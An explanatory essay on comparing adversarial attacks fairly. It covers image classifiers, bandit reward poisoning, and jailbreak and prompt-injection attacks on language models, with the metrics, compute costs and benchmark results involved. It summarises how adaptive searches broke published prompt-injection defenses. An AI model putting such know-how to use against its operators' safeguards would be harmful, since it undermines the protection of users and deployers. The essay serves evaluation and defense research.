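# Comparing adversarial attack methods fairly when their effectiveness and computing costs differ

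## What is compared when attacks are compared

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make a machine-learning system give a wrong answer or do something its operators meant to prevent. Researchers mount such attacks to find a system's weaknesses before someone hostile does. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024. Many papers introduce a new attack and report that it beats earlier ones. To judge such a claim, a reader has to know what counted as success and what resources each attack used.

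### Three kinds of attack

Some attacks target image classifiers, which are models that sort pictures into categories, for instance road signs into "stop" and "speed limit". The attacker alters a picture, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier puts it in the wrong category. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Vassilev and colleagues mention classifiers that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs, and security systems that misidentified people wearing glasses.

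Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway. People write some jailbreaks by hand as fixed templates. They find others by trying many variants of a request, or by using a second language model to revise the prompt after each refusal.

A third kind of attack misleads a system that learns from feedback. The simplest such system is a bandit algorithm, which a news site might use to choose which article to show. The algorithm picks an article, observes whether the visitor clicks, and gradually favors the articles that draw clicks. Jun, Ma and colleagues described the first attack on two popular bandit algorithms in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018). The attacker changes the rewards before they reach the algorithm, until it shows the article the attacker wants. Other attacks, such as the one in Telikani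 and Gandomi's *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (2026), leave the rewards alone and alter what the algorithm observes before it chooses.

Every attack has a threat model, the stated assumptions about what the attacker knows, what the attacker can change and what resources the attacker has. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the target's internals and its gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks more practical and justify white-box attacks as tests against a worst-case adversary. If a white-box attack outperforms a black-box attack, the difference may therefore be due mostly to the attacker's better information rather than a better method.

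### Measuring success

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which an attack achieves its stated goal. For images, the ASR means little without a perturbation budget, ε, which limits how much the attacker may alter the input. A common choice is 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The ASR at ε is the share of test images for which the attack finds a working change no larger than ε.

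Other papers drop the limit and look for the smallest perturbation that works. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) states both goals as optimization problems. One is to find the smallest perturbation that changes the model's output, and the other is to find the perturbation within the limit that changes the output most. Papers that look for the smallest perturbation tend to report the median size of the successful perturbations, which is also the perturbation budget at which half the attacks succeed.

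The two measures can rank attacks differently. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on five images with changes of 1, 2, 3, 6 and 12 brightness steps, and a rival needs 2, 2, 2, 9 and 9. At a limit of eight steps, the first attack has the higher ASR, 80% against 60%. But the rival has the smaller median change, 2 steps against 3, so a paper on either attack could truthfully report that its attack did better.

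Jailbreaks have no agreed equivalent of ε, since an attacker may rewrite the whole prompt. The position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025), cited here as *Position*, argues that the move from image perturbations to language models has made the field's problems less clearly defined and harder to evaluate. A jailbreak's ASR depends heavily on two choices that aren't apparent from the metric's name. One is the number of attempts. Studies often count a request as broken if any one of several attempts succeeds, and Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate how this affects the score in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. Given 90 independent attempts, an attack with a 1% chance per attempt succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%, although its chance on any single attempt is still 1%.

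The other choice is the judge, the program or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into less common languages. Its ASR was 96.0% under a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, and 2.7% under a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers point out that disagreement between judges does not prove which of them is wrong, but they also read 50 of the final responses from one target model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

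Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use a clinical trial as an analogy. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for two years, and 40% of patients on the old one survive for three. These figures don't show that the new treatment is better, because they cover different periods. They argue that papers on jailbreaks commonly make the same mistake by comparing success rates that are measured differently.

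### Victim regret

For a system that learns from feedback, a single success or failure tells little, because the damage builds up over many decisions. The usual measure is victim regret: the reward a learning system loses by choosing worse options than the best available, summed over time. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, define regret as the expected gap between what a perfect chooser would have collected and what the learner did collect. Over n rounds, this comes to

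R(n) = (b − r₁) + (b − r₂) + … + (b − rₙ)

where b is the expected reward of the best option and r₁, r₂ and so on are the expected rewards of the options the learner chose in each round. (Where the best option differs from one visitor to the next, b changes from round to round as well.)

In this example, a news site has three articles. Article A has a 0.8 chance of a click, article B 0.5 and article C 0.2. These chances are unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic simple. The attacker wants the site to show C.

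| Round | Choice without attack | Regret | Choice under attack | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 0.3 | B | 0.3 |
| 2 | A | 0.0 | C | 0.6 |
| 3 | A | 0.0 | C | 0.6 |
| Total | | 0.3 | | 1.5 |

Victim regret under attack is 1.5 clicks. The learner would have lost 0.3 of that anyway while finding out which article was best, so the attack accounts for 1.2. Over longer runs, how regret grows matters more than any one total. A sound learner makes fewer mistakes as it gains experience, so its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Liu and Shroff's attacker aims to make regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, which means the learner never recovers. Regret totals from runs of different lengths, or from sites with different gaps between articles, therefore can't be compared without adjustment.

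Regret can also mean an attack's shortfall against the best known attack. If the best known attack breaks 90% of cases and another breaks 72%, the second has a regret of 18 percentage points. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for attacks on image classifiers, measures a shortfall of this type under the name "optimality". It takes the smallest successful change that any of 102 attack implementations found for each image, and scores every attack from 0 to 1 by how close it came to this pooled best. The scores depend on which attacks are in the pool, so adding a strong new attack can lower the scores of older ones. It matters which kind of regret a paper reports, because an attacker wants victim regret to be high and shortfall to be low.

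### Two things called cost

Jun and colleagues write that the attacker, Alice, needs only "logarithmic effort". They define attack cost as the sum of the changes she makes to Bob's rewards, and this sum grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. It does not measure how much computing she does. Liu and Shroff also measure changes to the rewards, which their attacker keeps small and infrequent to avoid detection.

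Even this measure depends on how the changes are combined. Suppose one attacker changes a single reward by 0.7, and another changes two rewards by 0.4 each. If we add the changes, the first attacker's total is smaller, at 0.7 against 0.8. Liu and Shroff add them for attacks that run alongside the learner, but for attacks on stored data they take the square root of the summed squares. By that rule the first attacker's total is still 0.7 but the second's is about 0.57, so the order reverses.

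A compute budget limits the calls, operations, time or memory an attack may use. It has no fixed relation to the perturbation budget, since an attack can make tiny changes after an enormous search or large changes after almost no search. The terms can be confusing because "budget" is used for both limits. Cinà and colleagues, for example, use "FixedBudget" for attacks that work within a fixed perturbation limit and "query budget" for the number of passes through the model.

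An attacker can spend several different resources, and each way of counting has its own blind spot.

| Resource | What it counts | Where the count misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Forward and backward passes | Runs of the model from input to output, and runs in reverse to obtain gradients | Leaves out work done outside the model |
| Target calls | Responses obtained from the system under attack | Treats long and short responses alike |
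| Attacker calls | Responses obtained from a helper model | Treats large and small helpers alike |
| FLOPs | Floating-point operations, a count of arithmetic that does not depend on the hardware | Outsiders can only estimate it for closed models |
| Wall-clock time | Elapsed time from the start of an attack to its end on a particular machine | Changes with the machine and the code |
| Peak memory | The largest amount of memory in use at any moment of a run | Gives no idea of how long the run takes |
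| Money | Fees for model access and rented hardware | Changes with prices and contracts |
| Human hours | Time people spend on designing, tuning and checking | Hard to record, and hard to divide among uses |

The exact definition matters for all of these measures. Cinà and colleagues found that limiting attacks to the same number of iterations does not equalize their computation, because one iteration may take two passes through the model in one attack and many more in another. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts every separately generated response as a target call, even when several come from a single batched request. If an attack uses a judge while it runs, the judge uses computation too. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) measures the mean number of tokens (word fragments) per query and plots it against ASR.

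How demanding an attack appears depends on which resource is counted. In the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, a gradient-based attack called GCG produced one final response per request, while a rewriting attack produced up to 25. But GCG ran for 250 optimization steps with a batch of 512 candidates, so it used up to 128,000 candidate prompts to get that one response. Hand-written templates need no helper model and few target calls, but those counts leave out the hours somebody spent writing them.

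### Same spend or same result

Once researchers have settled on a resource, they can compare attacks in two ways. In a fixed-budget comparison, every attack gets the same amount of the resource, and the better attack is the one that achieves more with it. In a fixed-target comparison, every attack has to reach the same result, and the better attack is the one that uses less of the resource. The distinction comes from research on optimization algorithms. *COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016), which describes a benchmarking platform for such algorithms, explains it with a graph of results against effort, where a fixed budget is a vertical cut and a fixed target is a horizontal one. For attacks, the graph is a success-budget curve, which plots success against the resources an attack is allowed.

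In a hypothetical comparison, attack X breaks 50% of requests after 10 calls to the target model and 60% after 100. Attack Y breaks 20% after 10 calls, 50% after 40 and 90% after 100. X is therefore better with a budget of 10 calls, and Y is better with a budget of 100. To reach a 50% success rate, X needs a quarter as many calls as Y, but only Y reaches 80% within 100 calls. If a paper reports only one of these four results, its readers can't tell that the other attack does better at a different budget or success rate.

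Hansen and colleagues prefer fixed-target comparisons. They argue that "four times faster" has a plain meaning, while the value of halving the error is often unclear. This argument applies only partly to attacks, since a success rate is easier to interpret than an abstract error score, but it does apply when success rates are close to 100%. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical language models, one that complies with a harmful request at once and one that refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. With ten attempts allowed, the ASR is 100% for both. A fixed-target comparison shows the tenfold difference in effort, which is close to what classical computer security calls the work factor, the effort needed to break a system.

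Comparisons that use a fixed target have a different problem, because some methods never reach the target, as *Best practices for comparing optimization algorithms* (2017) notes. Ehghaghi and colleagues measure the computation an attack needs to break half of the requests, and record infinity for an attack that never does. Two attacks that stall at 15% and 45% therefore receive the same score. Neither type of comparison establishes which attack is better when one makes fewer calls to the target model and the other makes fewer calls to the attacker model. Researchers can instead report a Pareto front, the set of methods that no other method beats on one measure without being worse on another, though the front may contain several methods.

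Researchers have addressed these difficulties in four main ways. Some put effectiveness first and treat computing cost as a limit or a secondary measure. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), a follow-up to AttackBench, takes this approach and looks for the attack implementations that best expose a model's worst-case weaknesses. Others divide effectiveness by cost and compare the ratios, such as regret per second or per megabyte. He et al. allow every attack the same number of target calls and report attacker calls separately, because anyone can count calls, even to a closed model. Ehghaghi et al. convert the work of the target, the helper model and the judge into FLOPs, so that very different attacks share one scale.

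## The view that effectiveness comes first and cost second

People usually attack a system to find out whether they can rely on it. For that purpose, the best attack is the one that finds the worst failures, and its running time matters less. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) set out this reasoning for image classifiers in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They imagine a system that fails once in a billion random inputs. A test on a million random inputs would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, but an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random and may find it.

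An attack can show that a classifier is weak but not that it is strong, because it gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, the share of images the classifier still gets right under attack. Suppose a classifier gets every test image right when it isn't attacked, and an attack fools it on 60% of them. Its robust accuracy is then at most 40%. A better attack might lower that bound to 10%, but no valid attack can push it below the true value, so the lowest bound is the closest to the truth. A reader can't tell from a high bound alone whether the defense is good or the attack is poor.

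For the same reason, Carlini and colleagues want evaluators to pool their attacks image by image. If one attack breaks images 1 to 6 out of ten and another breaks images 4 to 8, the first leaves a robust accuracy of 40% and the second leaves 50%. Together they leave 20%. An evaluator who dropped the second attack because of its lower success rate would overstate the classifier's robust accuracy by a factor of two.

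One of the two possible mistakes is also much more serious than the other. At a hypothetical rental price of $2 an hour, a test that takes 150 hours on one processor costs $300. A company that skips the test to save that money may build a product on a defense that doesn't work. Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary, who knows how the defense works and will spend whatever time the best attack takes. The assumption that the adversary knows the defense comes from cryptography, where it dates back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883.

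### Running attacks to convergence

By 2019, researchers had broken most published defenses against adversarial examples, often soon after they appeared. Some of the original tests had relied on attacks that did too little computation to test a defense well. The Fast Gradient Sign attack, for instance, takes a single step, and many defenses stop it almost completely. Its inventors designed it to demonstrate a property of neural networks and never meant it as a serious test.

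Carlini and colleagues advise running an attack until it converges, meaning that more iterations no longer help. An evaluator can check this by plotting success against the number of iterations to see whether the curve flattens, or more simply by doubling the iterations to see whether the attack improves. At the common perturbation limit of 8/255, white-box attacks on standard image datasets generally converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations. Black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries, and some white-box evaluations have needed a million iterations. The researchers see little reason to limit iterations to save computation, since few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

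They give similar advice about an attack's settings, such as step size. Changing these settings can change the success rate by orders of magnitude, and the defaults suit the older defenses the attack's developers tested them on. An evaluator should therefore tune the attack to the defense being evaluated.

Computing may also take up a small part of the time needed to evaluate a defense. When Athalye, Carlini and a colleague examined a group of defenses from a 2018 conference, they spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as attacking them.

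### A 150-hour attack on image classifiers

In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) compared a slow new attack with three established ones: DeepFool, projected gradient descent (PGD) and Carlini–Wagner (CW). They timed all four on 500 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, using one graphics processor. Their perturbation budget ε limits the change to an image, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

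The table also gives results for a second classifier, which reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Its developers had trained it on adversarial examples to make it robust, but they limited the change to each pixel rather than the total change.

| Attack | Time for 500 CIFAR-10 images | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10, ε = 0.4 | Robust accuracy, MNIST, ε = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | Under a minute | 20.8% | 91.8% |
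| PGD, 10,000 starting points | About 18 hours for each value of ε | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| CW, 100,000 iterations | 55 hours | 9.2% | 64.4% |
| New attack | 150 hours | 9.8% | 3.2% |

The MNIST results are good evidence for putting effectiveness first. Anyone who tested the digit classifier with the three older attacks would have concluded that it withstood attack on at least half of the images, when it failed on nearly all of them. Combining attacks wouldn't have solved the problem either. At a smaller limit of 1.5, an earlier study combined the best results of 11 attacks on the same classifier and found a robust accuracy of 35%, while the new attack alone brought it down to 25.8%.

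The extra hours did not always produce a stronger attack. On the CIFAR-10 classifier used for the timings, CW did slightly better than the new attack at this limit in about a third of the time. Over three CIFAR-10 classifiers and five limits for each, CW came within 0.37 percentage points of the best result on average, and the new attack within 0.60. The times are for CIFAR-10 only, so they don't show how long the striking MNIST result took.

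PGD's 18-hour run measures robust accuracy at one fixed limit, so a researcher who wants the figure for another limit has to run it again. The other three attacks, including CW at 55 hours, look for the smallest change that works. One run of these covers every limit, because the researcher can count the images whose smallest successful change is larger than any given limit. PGD takes much less time than CW for a single limit, but for the five limits that Croce and colleagues used, it takes about 90 hours and CW still takes 55. With nine limits, PGD would take longer than even the 150-hour attack. (Carlini and colleagues point out that a binary search for each image's limit makes attacks like PGD more efficient.) A paper that lists "18 hours" and "55 hours" side by side should therefore state whether each time covers one limit or all of them.

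The experiment partly tests whether the new attack won on MNIST because of its method or because it used more computation. Croce and colleagues ran CW with 10,000 iterations and again with 100,000, which lowered the robust accuracy only from 65.2% to 64.4%. CW had nearly converged and was still missing most of the model's failures, so even longer runs at those settings would probably not have closed the gap. Increasing PGD's starting points from one to 10,000, however, lowered the robust accuracy from 81.2% to 53.6%. Extra computation was helping PGD a great deal, and each start had only 40 iterations, so part of its deficit may be due to too little computation.

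The CW result also shows a limit of the convergence test. A flat curve means that running this attack longer with these settings would find little more, but another attack may still find much more.

### Twelve defenses for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) made the same argument about language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction that a third party hides in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page. Most of the papers that introduced these defenses had reported near-zero attack success rates. According to Nasr and colleagues, such papers usually test a defense against a fixed list of known attack prompts, or against a generic automated attack run with little computing power.

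Nasr and colleagues gave considerable resources to adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the particular defense. They adapted existing ideas, including automated search guided by a language model, rather than proposing a fundamentally new attack. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

They tested seven of the defenses with automated search on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model carries out office and travel tasks with software tools. These are the attack success rates with two different models behind each defense:

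| Defense | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense, while the adaptive search broke the undefended model in 75% of scenarios. Testing with only the fixed attack would have made the undefended model look safe.

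The other five defenses did no better. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had a reported ASR of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and the search raised it to 96%. Adaptive attacks reached an ASR of 96% to 100% against RPO, Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, the attackers redirected the model to their own task, which it performed with more than 80% accuracy.

Nasr and colleagues explicitly assume an attacker with large computing resources because they want to know whether a defense works, and they leave aside how hard it is to break. They accept that some systems are secure only because breaking them would take more computation than anyone has, but they don't consider a defense secure if it can be broken with "a few days of GPU time".

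Their search made fairly few calls to the target. It stopped after 800 calls per scenario and usually leveled off after 100 to 200. Where it succeeded, the median number of calls ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the defense and the model. These counts leave out the work of the models that proposed and scored the attempts. Here too, the attack may be able to do better than the level where the search stopped improving. Results varied a lot between runs, and the researchers expect several independent runs to do better than one long one. They believe this would also raise the lower figures for GPT-5 Mini, but that is still a prediction.

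Work published in 2026 mostly supports the warning about fixed attacks, though the size of the effect varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful fixed and adaptive attacks on each of several defenses. With the small model Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. These gaps are far smaller than most in the table above, and attacks called "adaptive" vary widely in strength.

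At least one kind of defense has held up so far. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine defense configurations. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code checked each response before the user saw it and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. That result is encouraging, but by the worst-case argument it can't rule out an attack that nobody has tried.

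Nasr and colleagues also left out some defenses, such as CaMeL, that plan an agent's actions before it reads untrusted material. Their attack would have been bound to fail against these defenses in most of the scenarios they chose. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol for testing CaMeL and similar systems with strong adaptive attacks, and treats whether they would survive as an open question.

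Ehghaghi and colleagues draw a different lesson from the 12 broken defenses. They blame "incomplete cost accounting", because the usual tests treat all queries as if they took the same amount of compute, and they add that real attackers have limited resources. This diagnosis seems only partly right. A fixed list of old prompts would still be a weak test even if researchers recorded exactly how much compute it used. Better accounting would help measure how much effort each defense adds for the attacker, a question that Nasr and colleagues set aside.

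### Separating method from effort

The worst-case argument is a sound reason to assess a defense with the strongest attack available. If an attack succeeds within the threat model that the defense's developers stated, their claim of robustness is false, however long the attack took. But the attack's method isn't necessarily better than older ones, which may have been run with less time, fewer attempts or worse settings.

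Nasr and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared people with automated search. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, people succeeded in 100% and the search in 69%. However, the researchers counted a scenario as a success for people if any participant broke it, and sometimes hundreds tried, while the search had a single run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. A developer who wants to know whether the defenses are safe should look at the 100%, but someone deciding whether to hire testers or run a search can't learn much from it, as the researchers caution.

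To separate method from effort, researchers can give the older attack the same resources and the same tuning as the new one. Here is a made-up example:

| Attack | Iterations | Settings | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100 | Default | 40% |
| Old | 1,000 | Default | 58% |
| Old | 1,000 | Tuned | 68% |
| New | 1,000 | Tuned | 70% |

A paper that printed only the first and last rows would report a gain of 30 percentage points. The middle rows show that 18 of those points come from extra iterations and 10 from tuning. The new method accounts for the remaining two, which could easily be chance in a test on 100 cases.

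Tuning is easy to overlook because it happens before the final run. Suppose two attacks are equally good, and each setting a researcher tries is equally likely to give any ASR between 30% and 70%. A single setting chosen blindly will average 50%, while the best of nine will average 66%. A researcher who tries nine settings for a new attack and one for the baseline should therefore expect the new attack to lead by 16 points, even though it is no better.

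Croce and colleagues tried a range of settings for their own attack. For larger networks, they dropped CW from the comparison because it gave no meaningful results with its default settings. Their results for those networks therefore don't show how their new attack compares with a well-tuned CW.

*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) uses a more careful protocol that gives the older attacks the same 300 iterations, target models, judge and hardware as the new one. But the number of candidate prompts per iteration still varies, with two of the older attacks trying 512 and a closely related one trying 256. The older attacks also keep the settings from their original papers, apart from two adjustments to equalize the budget, and might do better with tuning.

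Comparisons of attacks that use a helper model must control for the helper as well. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, ran the same attack procedure with several helpers against Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Within 150 target calls, the attack broke none of the 100 scenarios with any of three older Gemini models as the helper, and 13 with Gemini 4 Argon as the helper. If a new attack uses a newer helper, its lead over older attacks may therefore come entirely from the helper. The experiment also fails the doubling test, because raising the limit from 150 calls to 320 increased the success rate from 13% to 34%. Kurakin and colleagues found it hard to compare their results with earlier adaptive attacks because most of the developers of those attacks had not released code or attacker models.

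Using the same attack on every defense is in some tension with adapting the attack to each one. *AgentSecBench* (2026) sets every defense the same tasks with the same attack, on the grounds that a comparison means little if one defense faces a stronger attack than another. But a fixed attack may be better suited to one defense than another, which is why Carlini and colleagues insist on adapting it. Researchers can meet both concerns by allowing the same resources against every defense and adapting the attack within that limit. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) equalizes the number of queries and the attacker's assumed capabilities, and AttackBench sets a common limit on passes through the model.

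The control adds computation to an evaluation, but any failure that the retuned older attack finds goes into the pool and tightens the estimate of the worst case. Even researchers who put effectiveness first run out of money and time. On their larger networks, Croce and colleagues cut PGD from 10,000 starting points to 1,000 because the full version required too much computation, and they tested 100 images instead of 500.

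## When dividing success by cost gives a sound measure

An efficiency ratio divides an attack's effectiveness by one of its costs, and under the right conditions it tells an attacker exactly which attack to choose. Suppose each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before. Let N be the average number of attempts up to and including the first success. The attacker always makes one attempt. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the attacker is back at the start, so

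N = 1 + (1 − p)N

which gives N = 1/p. A success therefore costs c/p on average. An attack that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time costs $8 per success. It beats a $5 attack that succeeds half the time, which costs $10 per success. The efficiency ratio p/c is the same quantity turned upside down, so it ranks the two attacks in the same order.

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) uses this formula to compare language models, and sets the cost to infinity for a model that never succeeds. The formula also holds if the attacker gives up after a fixed number of attempts. With p = 0.5 and a limit of two, the attacker makes 1.5 attempts on average and succeeds 75% of the time, so the average is still two attempts per success.

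The cost must include failed attempts. *SkillJuror* (2026), a study of AI agents, divides the resources used in all attempts by the number of successes. Averaging over only the successful attempts can give a very different figure. *h1* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, gives a hypothetical example in which an attempt solves a problem for $1 with probability 0.8, solves it for $100 with probability 0.1, or fails after spending $100. The successful attempts cost $12 on average, but total spending per success is about $23.

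The derivation assumes attempts are independent, equally likely to succeed and equally expensive on average. The attacker must also be able to keep trying and know when an attempt has worked. Many real attacks break at least one of these assumptions. A website may lock out a visitor after several failures, and an attack that revises its prompt after each refusal isn't repeating the same attempt. *COGNITION* (2025) measures how well language models solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors. It applies the formula only to retries that ignore feedback, and measures the success of adaptive retries directly.

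### Bits of security

Cryptographers use the same idea to measure how secure a system is. If an attack runs for time T and succeeds with probability ε, it takes T/ε time per success on average, and the base-2 logarithm of that time is the security in bits. An attack that takes 2⁶⁰ operations per run and succeeds once in 2²⁰ runs needs 2⁸⁰ operations per success, which gives 80 bits. The system's security is the lowest number of bits for any attack.

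Guessing a secret key fits the assumptions well. If an attacker tries a single 128-bit key, T is 1 and ε is 2⁻¹²⁸. If the attacker tries half the keys, T is 2¹²⁷ and ε is 1/2. The ratio gives 128 bits in both cases, as it should, because the second attack is just a longer run of the first.

The ratio works less well when the attacker has to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a string of bits is truly random or came from a generator. Blind guessing is right half the time, so cryptographers measure success by δ, the probability of a right answer minus the probability of a wrong one. An attack that is right 50.5% of the time has a δ of 0.01, so T/δ equals the time of 100 runs. But the attacker can't confirm the answer from any single run, and needs about 1/δ² runs, or 10,000, to distinguish such a small bias from chance.

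Micciancio and Walter therefore proposed a new measure in 2018. For yes-or-no questions, they replace ε with αδ², where α is the probability that the attack gives an answer and δ is its advantage over random guessing when it does. For the search for a long secret key, the measure is still T/ε.

The α matters because an attack may be able to detect which cases it can solve. Suppose an attack finds the right answer with certainty in 1% of cases and learns nothing about the rest. If it answers only in those cases, α is 0.01, δ is 1 and the measure is 0.01. If it also guesses in the rest, it is right 50.5% of the time, α is 1, δ is 0.01 and the measure is 0.0001. An evaluator who required an answer in every case would therefore overestimate the computation this attack needs by a factor of 100.

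The new measure also removed an anomaly in how generators were rated. A generator expands a short random seed of n bits into a longer string, and very fast attacks achieve a δ of about 2^(−n/2) against any generator. Under T/δ, no generator could therefore have more than n/2 bits of security, even one whose seed takes about 2ⁿ operations to find. Dividing by δ² instead of δ raises this limit to n bits.

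*Bit Security as Cost to Demonstrate Advantage* (Lee, 2024) proposed an alternative definition that covers both searches and yes-or-no questions. *Bit Security* (Micciancio and Schultz-Wu, 2024) studied how the competing definitions relate and found that the best attackers under the 2018 definition follow a simple threshold rule.

### Repeating a cheap attack

Suppose attack A succeeds on 20% of cases and takes one second per case, while attack B succeeds on 90% and takes ten seconds. A achieves 0.20 successes per second and B only 0.09, so A looks more than twice as efficient. This advantage is useful only if repeating A can produce new successes. If each run has an independent 20% chance of success on each case, ten runs take ten seconds per case and succeed on 1 − 0.8¹⁰ of the cases, or about 89%. If A is deterministic, it succeeds on the same 20% each time, so the nine extra runs add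 no successes.

Even with independent runs, A is faster only if the attacker can check the result after each one. An attacker who stops at the first success needs about 4.5 seconds per case on average. Without a way to check, the attacker has to make all ten runs, and A takes as long as B for almost the same result.

The ratio has no upper limit, although success can't exceed 100%. A trivial attack that spends a millisecond on each case and breaks 1% of them scores 10 successes per second, over 100 times B's score. If it can never break the other 99%, that score is of little use to anyone testing a defense.

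Success per unit of compute can also rise as an attack uses more compute. The attack that Kurakin and colleagues tested succeeded 34% of the time at their higher limit on calls, whereas extrapolating proportionally from the lower limit would have predicted about 28%.

### Targets of unequal difficulty

An average success rate can hide large differences between targets. Suppose each attempt has a 0.5 chance of success against half of the targets and a 0.01 chance against the other half. The average chance is 0.255, and dividing one by it gives 3.9 attempts per success. But the easy targets take two attempts on average and the hard ones take 100, so an attacker who has to break every target needs an average of 51 attempts per target. Dividing one by the average chance can underestimate this number but never overestimate it, because one divided by an average is never more than the average of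 the individual reciprocals.

The figure of 3.9 is still correct for an attacker who tries each target once and moves on. A fraudster who sends the same message to thousands of people may not care which of them respond. For attackers between these extremes, the cost depends on how long they persist:

| Attempts allowed per target | Targets broken | Mean attempts per target | Attempts per broken target | Extra attempts per extra broken target |
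|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 1.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 54.7% | 5.8 | 10.6 | 16.4 |
| 100 | 81.7% | 32.7 | 40.0 | 99.8 |
| No limit | 100% | 51.0 | 51.0 | 100.0 |

The first few attempts break most of the easy targets, so later attempts go almost entirely to hard ones. Huang (2026) proves in *The Retry Tax* that this pattern is general. If each task has a fixed chance of success and every attempt uses the same amount of compute, allowing more attempts never reduces the average compute per success below what it is with one attempt. The average stays the same only if all tasks are equally hard.

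For a limit of two attempts, Huang derives an exact formula:

cost per success with two attempts ÷ cost per success with one = 1 + V/Q

where V is the variance of the success probabilities across tasks and Q is the share of tasks completed within two attempts. If half the tasks have a 0.9 chance and half have 0.1, V is 0.16 and Q is 0.59. The second attempt then raises the average cost per success by 27%, from 2c to about 2.54c.

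Huang also calculated the effect from recorded runs of AI agents that repair software or serve customers. These agents don't attack anything, but the arithmetic is the same. For one coding agent on 500 tasks, allowing four attempts instead of one increased the completion rate from 59.7% to 70.0% and the cost per completed task from $0.70 to $1.32. The typical increase in cost per completed task was 77% across 12 other combinations of coding agent and settings, and 24% for four customer-service agents. The error therefore varies too much for a standard correction, and a researcher has to measure success for each target.

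### Baselines, averages and intervals

A ratio of regret to computing cost should leave out the regret that a learning system would have had without an attack. Suppose we measure regret in lost clicks, and a news site's algorithm loses 100 clicks without an attack. Attack X raises the loss to 150 clicks and takes one second, and attack Y raises it to 300 and takes three. If we divide the totals, X scores 150 clicks per second and Y scores 100. But X caused 50 of the lost clicks and Y caused 200, so the correct scores are 50 for X and about 67 for Y. Dividing the totals would also give 1,000 clicks per second to a program that did nothing for a tenth of a second, because the algorithm would still lose its usual 100 clicks.

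If the recorded cost includes the learning algorithm's own computing time, the researcher should make the same correction by subtracting the time of a run without the attack.

The method of averaging over several runs can also change the ranking. Suppose an attack causes 100 clicks of extra regret in one second on its first run and 100 in ten seconds on its second. The ratios are 100 and 10, with a mean of 55, but the attack caused 200 clicks in 11 seconds, or about 18 per second. A rival that causes 30 clicks per second in every run ranks lower if we average the ratios but higher if we divide total clicks by total time. Dividing the totals is better for anyone whose computing budget has to cover all the runs, because the mean of the ratios gives a one-second run as much weight as a ten-second run.

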